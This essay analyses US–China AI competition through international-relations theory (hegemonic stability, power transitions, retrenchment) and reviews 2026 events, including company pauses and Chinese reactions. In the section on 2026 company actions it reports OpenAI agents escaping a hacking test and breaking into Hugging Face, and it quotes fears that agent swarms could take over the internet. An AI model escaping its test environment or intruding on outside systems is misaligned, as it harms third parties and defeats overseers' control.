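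### What does MAIM ask of the leader?

MAIM requires the leading state to leave its most valuable technology open to attack. According to Delaney, someone who prefers MAIM to an American sprint might want the United States to build data centres far from homes and essential infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. The United States would also stop short of the highest level of computer security, so that rivals could see what its companies were doing and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. It would also try to make China more worried about the dangers of racing.

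An American government that has promised to extend its AI dominance is unlikely to accept this. Weak security would let China steal the models as well as sabotage them, and Russia could do the same. Theft would reduce the American lead, which might make sabotage seem less urgent, but it would also spread dangerous systems to governments that might handle them badly.

A leader could also decide later to protect its AI projects from sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja note that this would take a lot of time and effort, which might give rivals some warning. But the leader's own AI could speed up the work by finding flaws before attackers do. Mazarr warns that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone stopped it could block the attack altogether, which gives it an incentive to get there as fast as possible.

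A growing lead also makes any single delay less effective. A six-month setback would erase a six-month lead, but a rival three years behind would have to cause six such setbacks to catch up, while the leader's defences kept improving. As the lead grew, the rival would have more to fear and its threats would become less effective, so its best chance to attack would be early.

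## Does a dominant power keep the peace?

Many political scientists have argued, in work unrelated to AI, that a dominant state can keep the peace and that trouble comes when it weakens. The debate over sabotage, by contrast, treats a strong leader mainly as a threat to its rivals. History only partly supports the political scientists' view. Most great powers that fell in the economic rankings after 1870 pulled back without a major war, but the 1930s showed the danger of having no state both able and willing to lead.

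### What does a leader provide?

The economist Charles Kindleberger began the modern debate with *The World in Depression* (1973), a history of the 1930s slump. In a passage quoted by the Independent Institute, he concluded that the world economy needs "one stabilizer", a country that keeps its market open to goods that exporters can't sell elsewhere, lends abroad when other lenders stop, and provides emergency loans during a financial panic.

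These services are public goods, which means countries benefit from them whether or not they help pay, so each would rather leave the cost to others. Suppose protecting the sea lanes costs 10 a year and is worth 30 to the world, divided according to each country's share of trade. A country with half of world trade gains 15, so it will pay the whole cost even if nobody helps. If its share falls to 30%, it gains only 9 and stops paying. Nobody then protects the sea lanes, even though protection is worth three times its cost.

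This reasoning became known as hegemonic stability theory. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, describes it as the view that strong international rules are easier to develop when power is concentrated in one state.

Robert Gilpin applied similar reasoning to war in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). In his account, a dominant state protects others and sets rules that suit its own interests, and weaker states go along because they gain something and can't easily resist. Over time, the cost of defending its position rises, while the technology and methods that made it strong spread to its rivals. The rules then still favour the leader, which no longer has the power to enforce them. The leader can give up some commitments, but Gilpin thought this dangerous because it shows allies and rivals that the leader is weak. He believed such mismatches had usually ended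 in a great war over who would make the rules.

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separates a benevolent version of the theory, in which the leader provides public goods at its own expense, from a coercive version, in which it makes other states contribute. Smaller states would miss a benevolent leader, but they might welcome the decline of a coercive one.

### The interwar vacuum

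Kindleberger's main evidence was that nobody stopped the financial crisis of 1931. That May, Austria's largest bank failed, and the panic spread to Germany and then to Britain, which abandoned the gold standard in September. Britain had acted as a stabiliser before the First World War but could no longer afford to. The United States could afford to, but it had raised its tariffs in 1930 and did not see the crisis as its responsibility. *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis* (Eichengreen, 1996) summarises Kindleberger's argument that the world lacked a lender of last resort both able and willing to act.

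Security had a similar gap. In 1919 Britain and the United States promised to defend France against a German attack. The US Senate never approved the American treaty, and the British promise lapsed because it depended on the American one. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, neither Britain nor the United States used force to stop it.

The interwar years show that the absence of a leader can be dangerous, but they don't show that a leader's decline caused that absence. The world had a dominant economy in 1929, when the American economy was larger than those of Britain, France and Germany combined, but the American government didn't want to lead. If size alone determined leadership, the United States would have stepped in.

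It is also hard to separate the effect of the missing leader from the other causes of the war. Germany resented the peace settlement of 1919, and mass unemployment helped Hitler to power. Better emergency lending might have made the slump milder, but nobody can say whether it would have prevented the war.

### Could a small group replace the leader?

According to Snidal, the theory assumes that the issues at stake are public goods, and that states can't act together to supply them. Neither assumption always holds. A country can protect only its allies, or lower its tariffs only for countries that lower theirs in return, so it can make others contribute in return for these benefits.

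The sea-lane example shows how a small group could act together. If two countries each have 30% of world trade, neither will pay 10 alone to gain 9. If they split the cost, each pays 5 to gain 9, a net gain of 4. Neither would want to drop out, because the other would then stop paying too. So a leader's decline could increase cooperation, since a country that can no longer do everything alone has a reason to look for partners.

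Cooperation is harder when power is widely spread. If every country had 5% of world trade, each would gain 1.5, so at least seven would have to agree before their combined gain covered the cost. Each might also hope that some other country would take its place in the group.

Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal that a hegemon's decline need not end cooperation, but they thought his argument was unsound and replaced it with their own model.

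In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane argued that the institutions the United States built after 1945 could outlast its dominance. Through institutions, governments can learn what others are doing and avoid negotiating every deal from scratch. Governments that expect to meet again can also punish cheating. Keeping such an institution going takes less power than creating it, so a leader may be needed at the start and become less important later.

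*From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* proposes that several great powers can act together as a "group hegemon". They would need an organisation as well as combined strength, because without one they would lack trust and reliable information, and each would be tempted to break its promises.

Countries cooperated in this way before the institutions of 1945 existed. When Barings, a London bank, nearly collapsed in 1890, the Bank of England borrowed gold from France and Russia. Eichengreen argued in *Golden Fetters* (1992) that the gold standard before 1914 relied on such help more than on British leadership. If he is right, Britain, Kindleberger's example of a successful stabiliser, needed help from other countries.

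Most of this evidence comes from trade and finance, where a country that is cheated loses money and can retaliate next year. A country that relies on a partner's military promise may be unable to retaliate if the partner breaks it. Cooperation among a small group of countries is therefore more likely in a banking crisis than in an arms race.

### Is parity more dangerous than dominance?

Political scientists also disagree about which distribution of power makes war most likely. A. F. K. Organski proposed power transition theory in 1958, and he and Jacek Kugler tested it in *The War Ledger* (1980). They saw world politics as a pyramid with a dominant state at the top. In their view, states that benefit from the dominant state's rules are satisfied, and dissatisfied states are usually too weak to challenge it. The danger of war rises when a dissatisfied state becomes roughly as strong as the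 dominant one.

Organski and Kugler looked at the strongest states between 1860 and 1975. Major war broke out in half of the periods when one contender was overtaking another, and in none of the other periods. That fits their theory well, but there were so few major wars that interpreting one or two differently could change the result.

Balance-of-power theorists expect the opposite. In their view, a state facing an equal opponent can't count on an easy victory, whereas a dominant state can attack weaker ones at little risk. Weak states know this, so they arm themselves and form alliances against whoever is strongest.

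Robert Powell showed in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) why neither side is right in every case. In his model, the risk of war depends on whether states already have about as much as they could expect to win by fighting. Suppose, as in Fearon's example, that two states dispute something worth 1 and each would lose 0.1 in a war. A challenger with an even chance of winning expects 0.4 from fighting. It would gain from war if it currently holds 0.3 but not if it holds 0.45, so parity is dangerous only in the first case.

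Dominance can be dangerous for the same reason. A state with a 90% chance of winning expects 0.8 from war, so it could gain by attacking if it holds only 0.7 and a weak neighbour holds the other 0.3. The two sides could still settle peacefully, but they may fail to if they misjudge each other's strength or face the commitment problem that makes a declining state distrust a rising one. In Powell's model, a state is "dissatisfied" when it expects more from war than it already holds, so the leader can be dissatisfied as well as the challenger.

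### Why one great power still has wars

After the Soviet Union collapsed, scholars could study a world in which one state had no equal. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth argued that such a world should be peaceful, because no state could hope to win a long struggle against the United States, and the United States had both the means and the motive to calm disputes among other states.

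Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, agrees that having a single dominant power rules out war between great powers, since there is only one. But the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. He compares this with earlier periods by counting "great-power years", so that one year with five great powers counts as five.

| | Several great powers (1816–1945) | Two (1946–1989) | One (1990–2011) |
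|---|---|---|---|
| **Great-power years** | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| **Share of them at war** | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| **Wars involving a great power** | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| **Wars per great-power year** | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |

How badly these figures reflect on a dominant power depends largely on the unit. Counted by calendar years, a new war involving a great power began about every four years when there were several great powers, every fifteen years when there were two, and every five and a half years when there was one. By that measure, American dominance was less peaceful than the Cold War but slightly more peaceful than the century before it. It was also far less deadly than that century, which included both world wars. Monteiro himself says that 22 years is too short for a proper test.

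During the Cold War, a weak state at odds with one superpower could ask the other for protection. Monteiro argues that when there is only one great power, a weak state that opposes it has no other protector, so it has a strong reason to arm itself. The great power sees this as a threat and may attack before the weak state is ready. Monteiro gives the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example, although Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korea told American officials that it had nuclear weapons.

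Terhalle (2011), in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, replies that Monteiro neglects domestic politics when he explains which countries a lone great power attacks. The objection is fair for Iraq. The United States was just as dominant in the 1990s, but it invaded only after the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed what American voters would support.

Monteiro does not think withdrawal would solve the problem. If the great power stopped managing other regions, it would fight fewer wars itself, but regional powers would be freer to fight each other.

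### What do great powers do when they decline?

If Gilpin was right, declining powers should rarely manage to pull back safely. To test this, MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, identified 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power lost a place in the ranking by size of economy and did not regain it for at least five years.

According to their Belfer Center summary, *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, between 11 and 15 of these states retrenched, meaning they cut their commitments to match their means. War broke out around the time of the change in rank in only one to four cases. Over five years, declining states cut their military personnel by 0.8% on average, while other great powers added 2.1%. The declining states still increased their military spending, but by 2.2%, compared with 8.4% for the other powers. They were also about a quarter less likely to start or be drawn into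 a dispute between states.

Six of the 15 states that retrenched later regained their old rank, and none of the three that did not retrench did. This comparison is too small to show that retrenchment caused the recoveries. If the six recoveries had been scattered at random among the 18 cases, there would have been about a 27% chance that all six fell among the 15 that retrenched. States may also have chosen to retrench when their surroundings were already fairly safe, which would make retrenchment look more peaceful than it is.

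*Twilight of the Titans* (2018) expands the two scholars' argument and covers 16 cases. Defense One (2018) objects that Britain is the declining power in six of them and Germany the rising power in eight, so the cases are far from independent. It also argues that falling from first place matters more than falling from fourth to fifth. This second objection is serious because the clearest case of a leader losing first place is the United States overtaking Britain in the 1870s. That transition was peaceful, but the two countries had unusually close ties, so it is weak evidence about the United States and China.

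Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, accepts the book's main argument but criticises how it measures decline. By the book's economic measure, neither the United States nor China has ever declined as a great power. That measure misses the American troubles of the 1970s and the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign of 1958 to 1962, during which tens of millions of people starved. China became more aggressive in those years, breaking with the Soviet Union and attacking India. After the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution, the same government, still led by Mao, responded to weakness in the opposite way, by becoming more cautious and seeking better relations with Washington.

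Zelikow's most troubling example is Russia. After losing a war to Japan and facing a revolution in 1905, it gave up its ambitions in East Asia, settled old quarrels with Britain and rebuilt its economy and army. This retrenchment was very successful, but a recovering state can frighten its neighbours as much as a declining one. Russia's recovery alarmed Germany, which expected to be in a much weaker position within a few years, and made Russian leaders readier to stand firm in the crisis of July 1914.

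Fear of being overtaken does not always lead to war. According to The American Interest (2018), some American strategists wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, before it had a usable nuclear arsenal, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar case. American leaders rejected the idea. The article still treats such fear as a lasting source of danger, and describes Russia's wars against weaker countries as attempts to recover lost influence.

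### The argument over American withdrawal

The largest test of these ideas would be the United States giving up its alliances. Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth argue against this in *Don't Come Home, America* (2013). They say American guarantees in Europe, East Asia and the Middle East deter aggressors and restrain the countries they protect. For example, Washington opposed Taiwanese moves towards independence in 2002–03 and 2007–08 while deepening its defence ties with the island. Taiwan could not ignore this opposition because it depended on American help.

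A guarantee can also stop an ally from seeking nuclear weapons. When the Nixon administration reduced its commitments in Asia, South Korea took the first steps towards a bomb and arranged to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France. In 1975, the United States pressed it to stop. Later that year, South Korea indicated that it would resume the work if it lost American nuclear protection.

Brooks and colleagues fear that a full withdrawal would lead several countries to acquire nuclear weapons. They accept that these weapons may keep two rational rivals at peace, but they are less confident of this as the number of nuclear states grows. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, and twenty form 190. Most of those pairs would have no quarrel, but there would be many more chances for an accident or a misjudged crisis.

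Barry Posen makes the opposing case in *Restraint* (2014). He thinks oceans and nuclear weapons already make the United States very safe. He also thinks its protection lets rich allies spend too little on their own defence and encourages some to take risks they would otherwise avoid. He wants the United States to bring most of its forces home gradually and let its allies defend themselves. The Cato Institute's *Security Threats in Contemporary World Politics* adds that alliances are likely to fail where war is most likely, and are mostly unnecessary elsewhere.

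Brooks and colleagues concede that a state with forces all over the world has more opportunities to use them. But they argue that the case against American alliances relies heavily on one mistake, the Iraq war, which accounted for 67% of the casualties and 64% of the spending in all American wars between 1990 and about 2010. They expected the war to make the United States more cautious, as Vietnam had. The war with Iran in 2026 suggests that this caution had limits.

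Much of this dispute is about what serves the United States. Some supporters of withdrawal expect more wars in Europe and Asia without American troops, but don't think the United States should pay to prevent them. They agree with Brooks and colleagues that withdrawal would make the world more dangerous. Other supporters disagree because they think both regions would stay peaceful. This disagreement varies by region. Brooks and colleagues report that few experts expect great-power rivalry to return to Europe after an American withdrawal, but that many are pessimistic about East Asia.

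Nobody can settle this from the record, because the United States has kept its main alliances since the early Cold War. Brooks and colleagues call withdrawal "a massive experiment", which is a good reason for caution but not evidence of how it would turn out.

### When can a leader pull back safely?

Past declines and withdrawals suggest that four conditions matter most.

| | Safer | More dangerous |
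|---|---|---|
| **Speed of decline** | Slow enough for governments to adjust | Sudden |
| **The challenger** | Does well under the existing rules | Wants to overturn them |
| **Allies** | Can defend themselves or find a new protector | Depend on the leader alone |
| **The withdrawal** | Announced, gradual and clear | Hurried or ambiguous |

The evidence on whether faster decline makes war more likely is mixed. Powell's later work on the commitment problem suggests that sudden decline is the most likely to cause war. MacDonald and Parent find that states that fall faster retrench more and are less likely to start or escalate disputes. Both may be right, because even the fastest declines in MacDonald and Parent's data took years, which gave governments time to notice their position and make new alliances. They would have much less time if an intelligence explosion changed the balance within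 months.

Britain's dealings with the United States show how a leader can keep a challenger satisfied. Britain agreed to arbitration in a dispute over Venezuela's border in the 1890s, and in 1901 it gave up its right to share control of a future canal through Central America. The United States got what it wanted in its own region without fighting Britain. Germany was harder to satisfy, partly because it was much closer to Britain. A challenger is also easier to identify as satisfied after a peaceful transition than before one, so a challenger's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a future transition will be peaceful.

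Whether allies can cope when a dominant power withdraws often depends on whether another state can take its place. Parent's *Retrenchment and Regional Tradeoffs*, which discusses work by Kyle Haynes, advises a declining state to pull back earlier where a friendly successor can uphold the regional order. In February 1947 Britain told Washington that it would stop its aid to Greece and Turkey within six weeks, and the United States took over despite the short notice. If the United States withdrew from Asia today, no country of similar strength would be ready to replace it. South Korea's history suggests that some allies could defend themselves only by building nuclear weapons, which would create a new danger.

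Announcing a withdrawal in advance gives allies time to prepare. In January 1968 Britain announced that it would withdraw its forces from Malaysia, Singapore and the Persian Gulf by the end of 1971. Malaysia and Singapore used the time to agree on new defence arrangements with Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The notice also helped Iran, which seized three small islands in the Gulf as British protection ended, but no major war followed.

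A half-finished withdrawal may be the worst choice. Monteiro warns that a great power that leaves some regions but stays in others, or keeps only some of its promises, can face the dangers of both dominance and disengagement. Other states can't tell what it will still fight for. The United States withdrew its combat troops from South Korea in 1949, and in January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson left the country out of his description of the American defence line in Asia. Historians disagree about how much his speech mattered, but Stalin, who had earlier refused to support a North Korean invasion, soon changed his mind. North Korea invaded in June, and the United States sent its army back and fought for three years.

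## What happens if the leading AI state slows down or loses its lead?

The great powers that declined after 1870 did so over years or decades, but the American lead in AI is only about four to eight months and could disappear much faster. The United States might slow down on purpose to make its systems safer, China might catch up while American companies were still going as fast as they could, or a domestic crisis such as a collapse in investment might leave those companies unable to continue. The gap might shrink by the same number of months in each case, but only a deliberate slowdown would improve safety and let the United States speed up again when it chose.

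### The case for a safe lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country needs a lead to be careful. He expected an intelligence explosion within a few years and thought that getting the resulting systems under control would take time. A country a year or two ahead could use part of its lead for safety research at the critical point, while one only a month or two ahead would have no time to spare. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can also take precautions in proportion to its lead without being overtaken.

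Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a political version the same year in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would get ahead by developing AI quickly and denying its rivals advanced chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with any country that supported it. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than competing. In a February 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he compared powerful AI to a new country of ten million people as able as Nobel laureates. In May 2026, Anthropic called for a "commanding lead" by 2028 to avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race" with China.

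The argument works only if the leader eventually uses its lead to improve safety. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* recalls earlier estimates that put the American lead at 12 to 14 months, and nobody slowed down then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that there was little to gain from slowing down, and compares studying the dangers of AI on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology on bacteria. If he is right, a lead helps only a country that still has it when its models are worth slowing down to study.

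People who want a larger lead first may also make the problem worse. Qian lists the ways they hope to widen the gap, and one is to use AI to speed up AI research, which is the same process the lead is supposed to provide time to control.

### Why a wide lead can frighten a rival

Chinese leaders have little reason to regard an American lead as a margin for safety. Under Amodei's 2024 plan, they would have to choose between joining a coalition on its terms and facing a stronger enemy. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. Balance-of-power theorists would expect China to arm itself and look for allies.

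Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, Stalin set up a committee with sweeping powers to build a Soviet atomic bomb. His scientists tested one in August 1949, with help from stolen American designs, ending a four-year American monopoly. The monopoly had turned a small Soviet wartime project into a national priority, but it had not provoked a Soviet attack.

China could resist a growing American lead without using force. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Beijing could restrict exports of the rare earths used in American missiles and drones, and American data centres depend on many Chinese components. But China would probably want its own technology even if the American lead were small. Its government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before Washington restricted sales of advanced chips. A wider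 lead may mainly affect how urgently China tries to catch up.

It also matters whether Chinese leaders think anyone can turn a lead in AI into domination. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* described a Chinese strategy of spending ten years catching up in chips, accepting models one to two years behind, and getting ahead by using AI in factories and weapons. The essay inferred that Chinese leaders did not really believe in superintelligence, because such a gap would otherwise have worried them more.

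That inference looks weaker now. On 14 September 2026 a Chinese standards body published a safety framework that described AI as tending towards "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI to build better AI. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* quotes the framework's warning that AI might develop beyond human control. If Chinese leaders come to expect an intelligence explosion, they may become less patient with an American lead.

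### Is a wide lead safer than a narrow one?

The table combines these arguments with the earlier models of risky races and preventive attacks.

| | Wide lead | Narrow lead | No lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader's room for safety** | Large, if it is willing to use it | Small, because the laggard could overtake it | None if the race is almost over; more if both sides can wait |
| **Laggard's temptation to gamble on unsafe AI** | Low, because its AI has little chance of winning | High, if it hates the thought of losing | Lower between bitter rivals, because each can hope to win later with safer AI |
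| **Laggard's motive to attack** | Strong if it fears domination, but a short delay would do little for it | Strong if it fears domination, because a short delay could put it level | Weak, unless it expects to fall behind again |
| **Leader's motive to attack** | Weak, as long as it expects to stay ahead | Strong, if it expects to lose its lead for good | Weak, unless it expects its rival to pull ahead |

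Widening the lead gives the leader more time for safety and makes a gamble less useful to the laggard, but it also gives the laggard more reason to fear what the leader will do next. Closing the gap reduces that fear, but in the process it makes the leader hurry and may tempt it to attack. The risks from haste, gambling, fear and attack can all be high when the lead is narrow, so moving from a wide lead to none could be more dangerous than staying at either point.

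The total danger depends mostly on whether the winner could gain lasting dominance. If it could, neither side can accept losing, and both have a motive to attack when the gap is small. A wide lead would protect the leader from a reckless rival, but it would also make the rival fear for its survival. Fearon argues that the winner could not dominate a nuclear power. If so, both sides' motives to attack are much weaker and accidents become the main danger. A wide lead is then clearly better than a narrow one, provided the leader uses it to prevent accidents.

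### How much of its lead would the United States lose by slowing down?

If the United States slowed down, China would be unlikely to carry on at the same speed and overtake it, according to ChinaTalk, because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones. Many Americans assume that China would overtake the United States in that case.

If American companies kept building at full speed but tested each model for six more months before releasing it, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy it. The gap might then stay the same or even grow. But the delay would not slow the development of more capable AI inside the American companies, whose own agents caused some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 during training and testing.

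A limit on the computing power that companies use for research would slow development itself. It would shorten the United States' lead, but by less than it might seem, because each step up in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last. The estimate that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should be worth about 13 months gives a rough idea of the loss. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each halving would shorten the lead by just over three months. A seven-month lead would shrink to about four months if American companies gave up half their computing power, and would almost disappear if they gave up three-quarters.

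Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also finds that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because extra chips bring diminishing returns, he thinks the company's advantage makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when both companies have equally good models. The American company could therefore match the Chinese company's speed with less than 30% of its own computing power. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests using the freed chips to serve paying customers and do safety research.

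Both arguments assume that the United States keeps its advantage in chips. Parrack considers what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. The Chinese project might then have as many chips as any single American company.

China may also come to depend less on American models. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers, and that early evidence from Anthropic suggests this has cut the useful data available to companies copying the models by 90 to 99%. But customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, so Chinese companies can train on those. If hiding the reasoning works, the American lead should grow, but holding back new models would do less to slow China because Chinese companies would already be learning less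 from them.

### What if the United States doesn't choose to slow down?

If China catches up while American companies are still developing AI at full speed, the United States loses its lead without making anything safer. Going faster may not prevent this. An essay in Lawfare argues that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, because they copy the leader's discoveries.

Even if Chinese models matched American ones, the United States would still be more powerful because it could run more AI workers in its economy or armed forces, about nine times as many by Parrack's estimate. It could use several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. An American president who understood this would have less reason to panic or order an attack if a Chinese model topped the rankings.

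A president might also panic too early. Asia Society puts the US lead at only two to three months, well below what most careful tests found in 2026. If Washington acted on the lowest estimate, it could rush when it still had time to be careful.

A crisis at home could do more lasting damage. In Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026), the greatest worry is that talented people from abroad will stop coming. Germany lost its strength in physics partly because the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists in 1933. Several of them, including Hans Bethe, later worked on the Manhattan Project. The damage took years to show, and the government could not undo it when it wanted its own bomb.

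A financial crash might be easier to recover from. When the telecoms boom ended in 2001, many companies that had laid optical fibre went bankrupt, but their cables stayed in the ground and other companies bought them cheaply. Data centres would also survive the failure of the companies that built them, although the chips would soon be out of date. A crash would probably slow China too, since its companies would have fewer new American models to copy.

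Unlike a planned slowdown, a crash might hurt safety as well as speed, because a company short of money may cut research that brings in no revenue, including safety research. The government might also see no way to regain its lead. In theory, a leader then has the strongest reason to attack, though a country in crisis may be unable to start a war.

### What did American companies do in 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum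 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many signatories thought the industry might soon have to slow down, but that no company felt able to do so alone.

OpenAI stopped some of its work, mainly because its systems were misbehaving. It reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks in August. It stopped training again in September, after another escape, and then cancelled the release of a new model. Parrack estimates that setbacks like these delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. He argues that a steadier pace might have avoided them, in which case going more slowly might not delay the United States.

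In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He wanted companies to keep training models but have enough time to make them safe.

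Most of Amodei's plan depended on other people. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that the only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Limiting the speed of AI development would require an agreement among American companies, which might need an exemption from competition law, and later an agreement with China. Amodei compared a global speed limit to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles and thought it just about possible.

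The White House refused to slow the AI industry down. President Trump called efforts to do so part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States (KNBA, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). His reason was that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

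In November Anthropic went a little further without the government, delaying the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised not to use any new frontier model for research on better AI during the first 14 days after training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejected a complete stop, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

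Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models would be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. Only the legal version could therefore provide roughly the extra year that Amodei hopes for. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because a company could continue research with its older models while it waited.

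### How did China respond?

Chinese officials and state media treated Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold China back. They could cite his call for tighter limits on chips and on copying, which he believed would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). A Foreign Ministry spokesman accused him of "fearmongering", and the state-run China Daily compared the proposal to a club that writes its membership rules before it announces the guest list.

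China's minister of state security made a similar complaint in an article that weekend. According to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, he called AI a new arena of great-power rivalry and accused some countries of using national security as an excuse to keep others from advanced technology.

Global Times, another state-run newspaper, was just as suspicious of the companies' motives. Its *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that companies calling for a slowdown were still buying more computing power, releasing new models and preparing to sell shares. The criticism was reasonable in September, before Anthropic delayed its next model.

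Chinese companies did not slow down either. They released 16 models in one month, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, and a DeepSeek engineer said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. Kanchwala reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Gao Wen, a prominent Chinese computer scientist, also put development first in December.

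The response was also partly conciliatory. China Daily's editorial said the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone, and it welcomed the planned talks on AI safety. The Chinese framework published the same day listed one of the dangers that had persuaded Amodei to write his essay. Beijing seems to have objected more to his remedy, and to the motives it saw behind that remedy, than to his account of the risk.

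### Why do companies' pauses tell us little about states?

An American company that slows down does not slow the United States. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, shortly before Anthropic announced its delay. A Chinese planner tracking American AI development as a whole would not have seen a pause.

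The pauses were also too short to test how a rival state would react. Chinese companies plan models many months ahead, so the 16 releases probably reflect decisions they made before Amodei's essay. OpenAI's pauses are even weaker evidence about restraint between rivals, because a company that stops to repair a dangerous system may restart as soon as it has fixed the problem, whatever its competitors are doing.

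China's refusal is equally hard to interpret, because no government had offered it a deal. Washington had refused to slow down, and Amodei wanted China to cooperate while losing access to American chips. In KNBA's report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation could look like on those terms. Beijing might respond differently if Washington limited its own companies and let Chinese inspectors verify the limits, though Chinese officials' hostility gives little reason to expect an easy agreement.

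Even so, companies can affect relations between states. In *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) observes that China's commerce ministry treated a personal essay by Amodei, a chief executive, as if it were White House policy. The ministry called it further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony". Amodei could not commit his government to restraint, but his hope for a wider American lead still confirmed Chinese fears.

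## What happens if the United States stops setting rules and protecting allies?

The United States could keep the best AI in the world but no longer lead by making rules that other governments accept or by protecting its allies. Since January 2025 it has rejected global rules for AI and ordered its withdrawal from dozens of international bodies, but it has kept its alliance treaties and built an AI coalition of its own. It has therefore freed itself from many limits on its power without giving up much of that power, which is unlikely to reassure China.

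Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, distinguish being ahead in a technology from leading other countries in it. Usain Bolt was the world's fastest sprinter, but his competitors did not regard him as their leader. Sebastian Coe, also an Olympic champion, later became president of World Athletics, which let him change the sport itself. By this standard, a state leads when others accept its rules. The United States led in this sense when it banned Huawei equipment and many other countries followed, even though the equipment was good value.

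### What has Washington given up?

In February 2025 the United States refused to sign the final statement of the AI summit in Paris. It warned that regulation could slow innovation, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, restated this position at the next summit, in Delhi. He complained of a "general atmosphere of fear" in international forums and said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He wanted each country to make its own rules.

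The same month, the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a new scientific panel on AI. The United States insisted on a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel and a related forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Australia, Canada and South Korea, all close US allies, joined the European Union in welcoming the panel.

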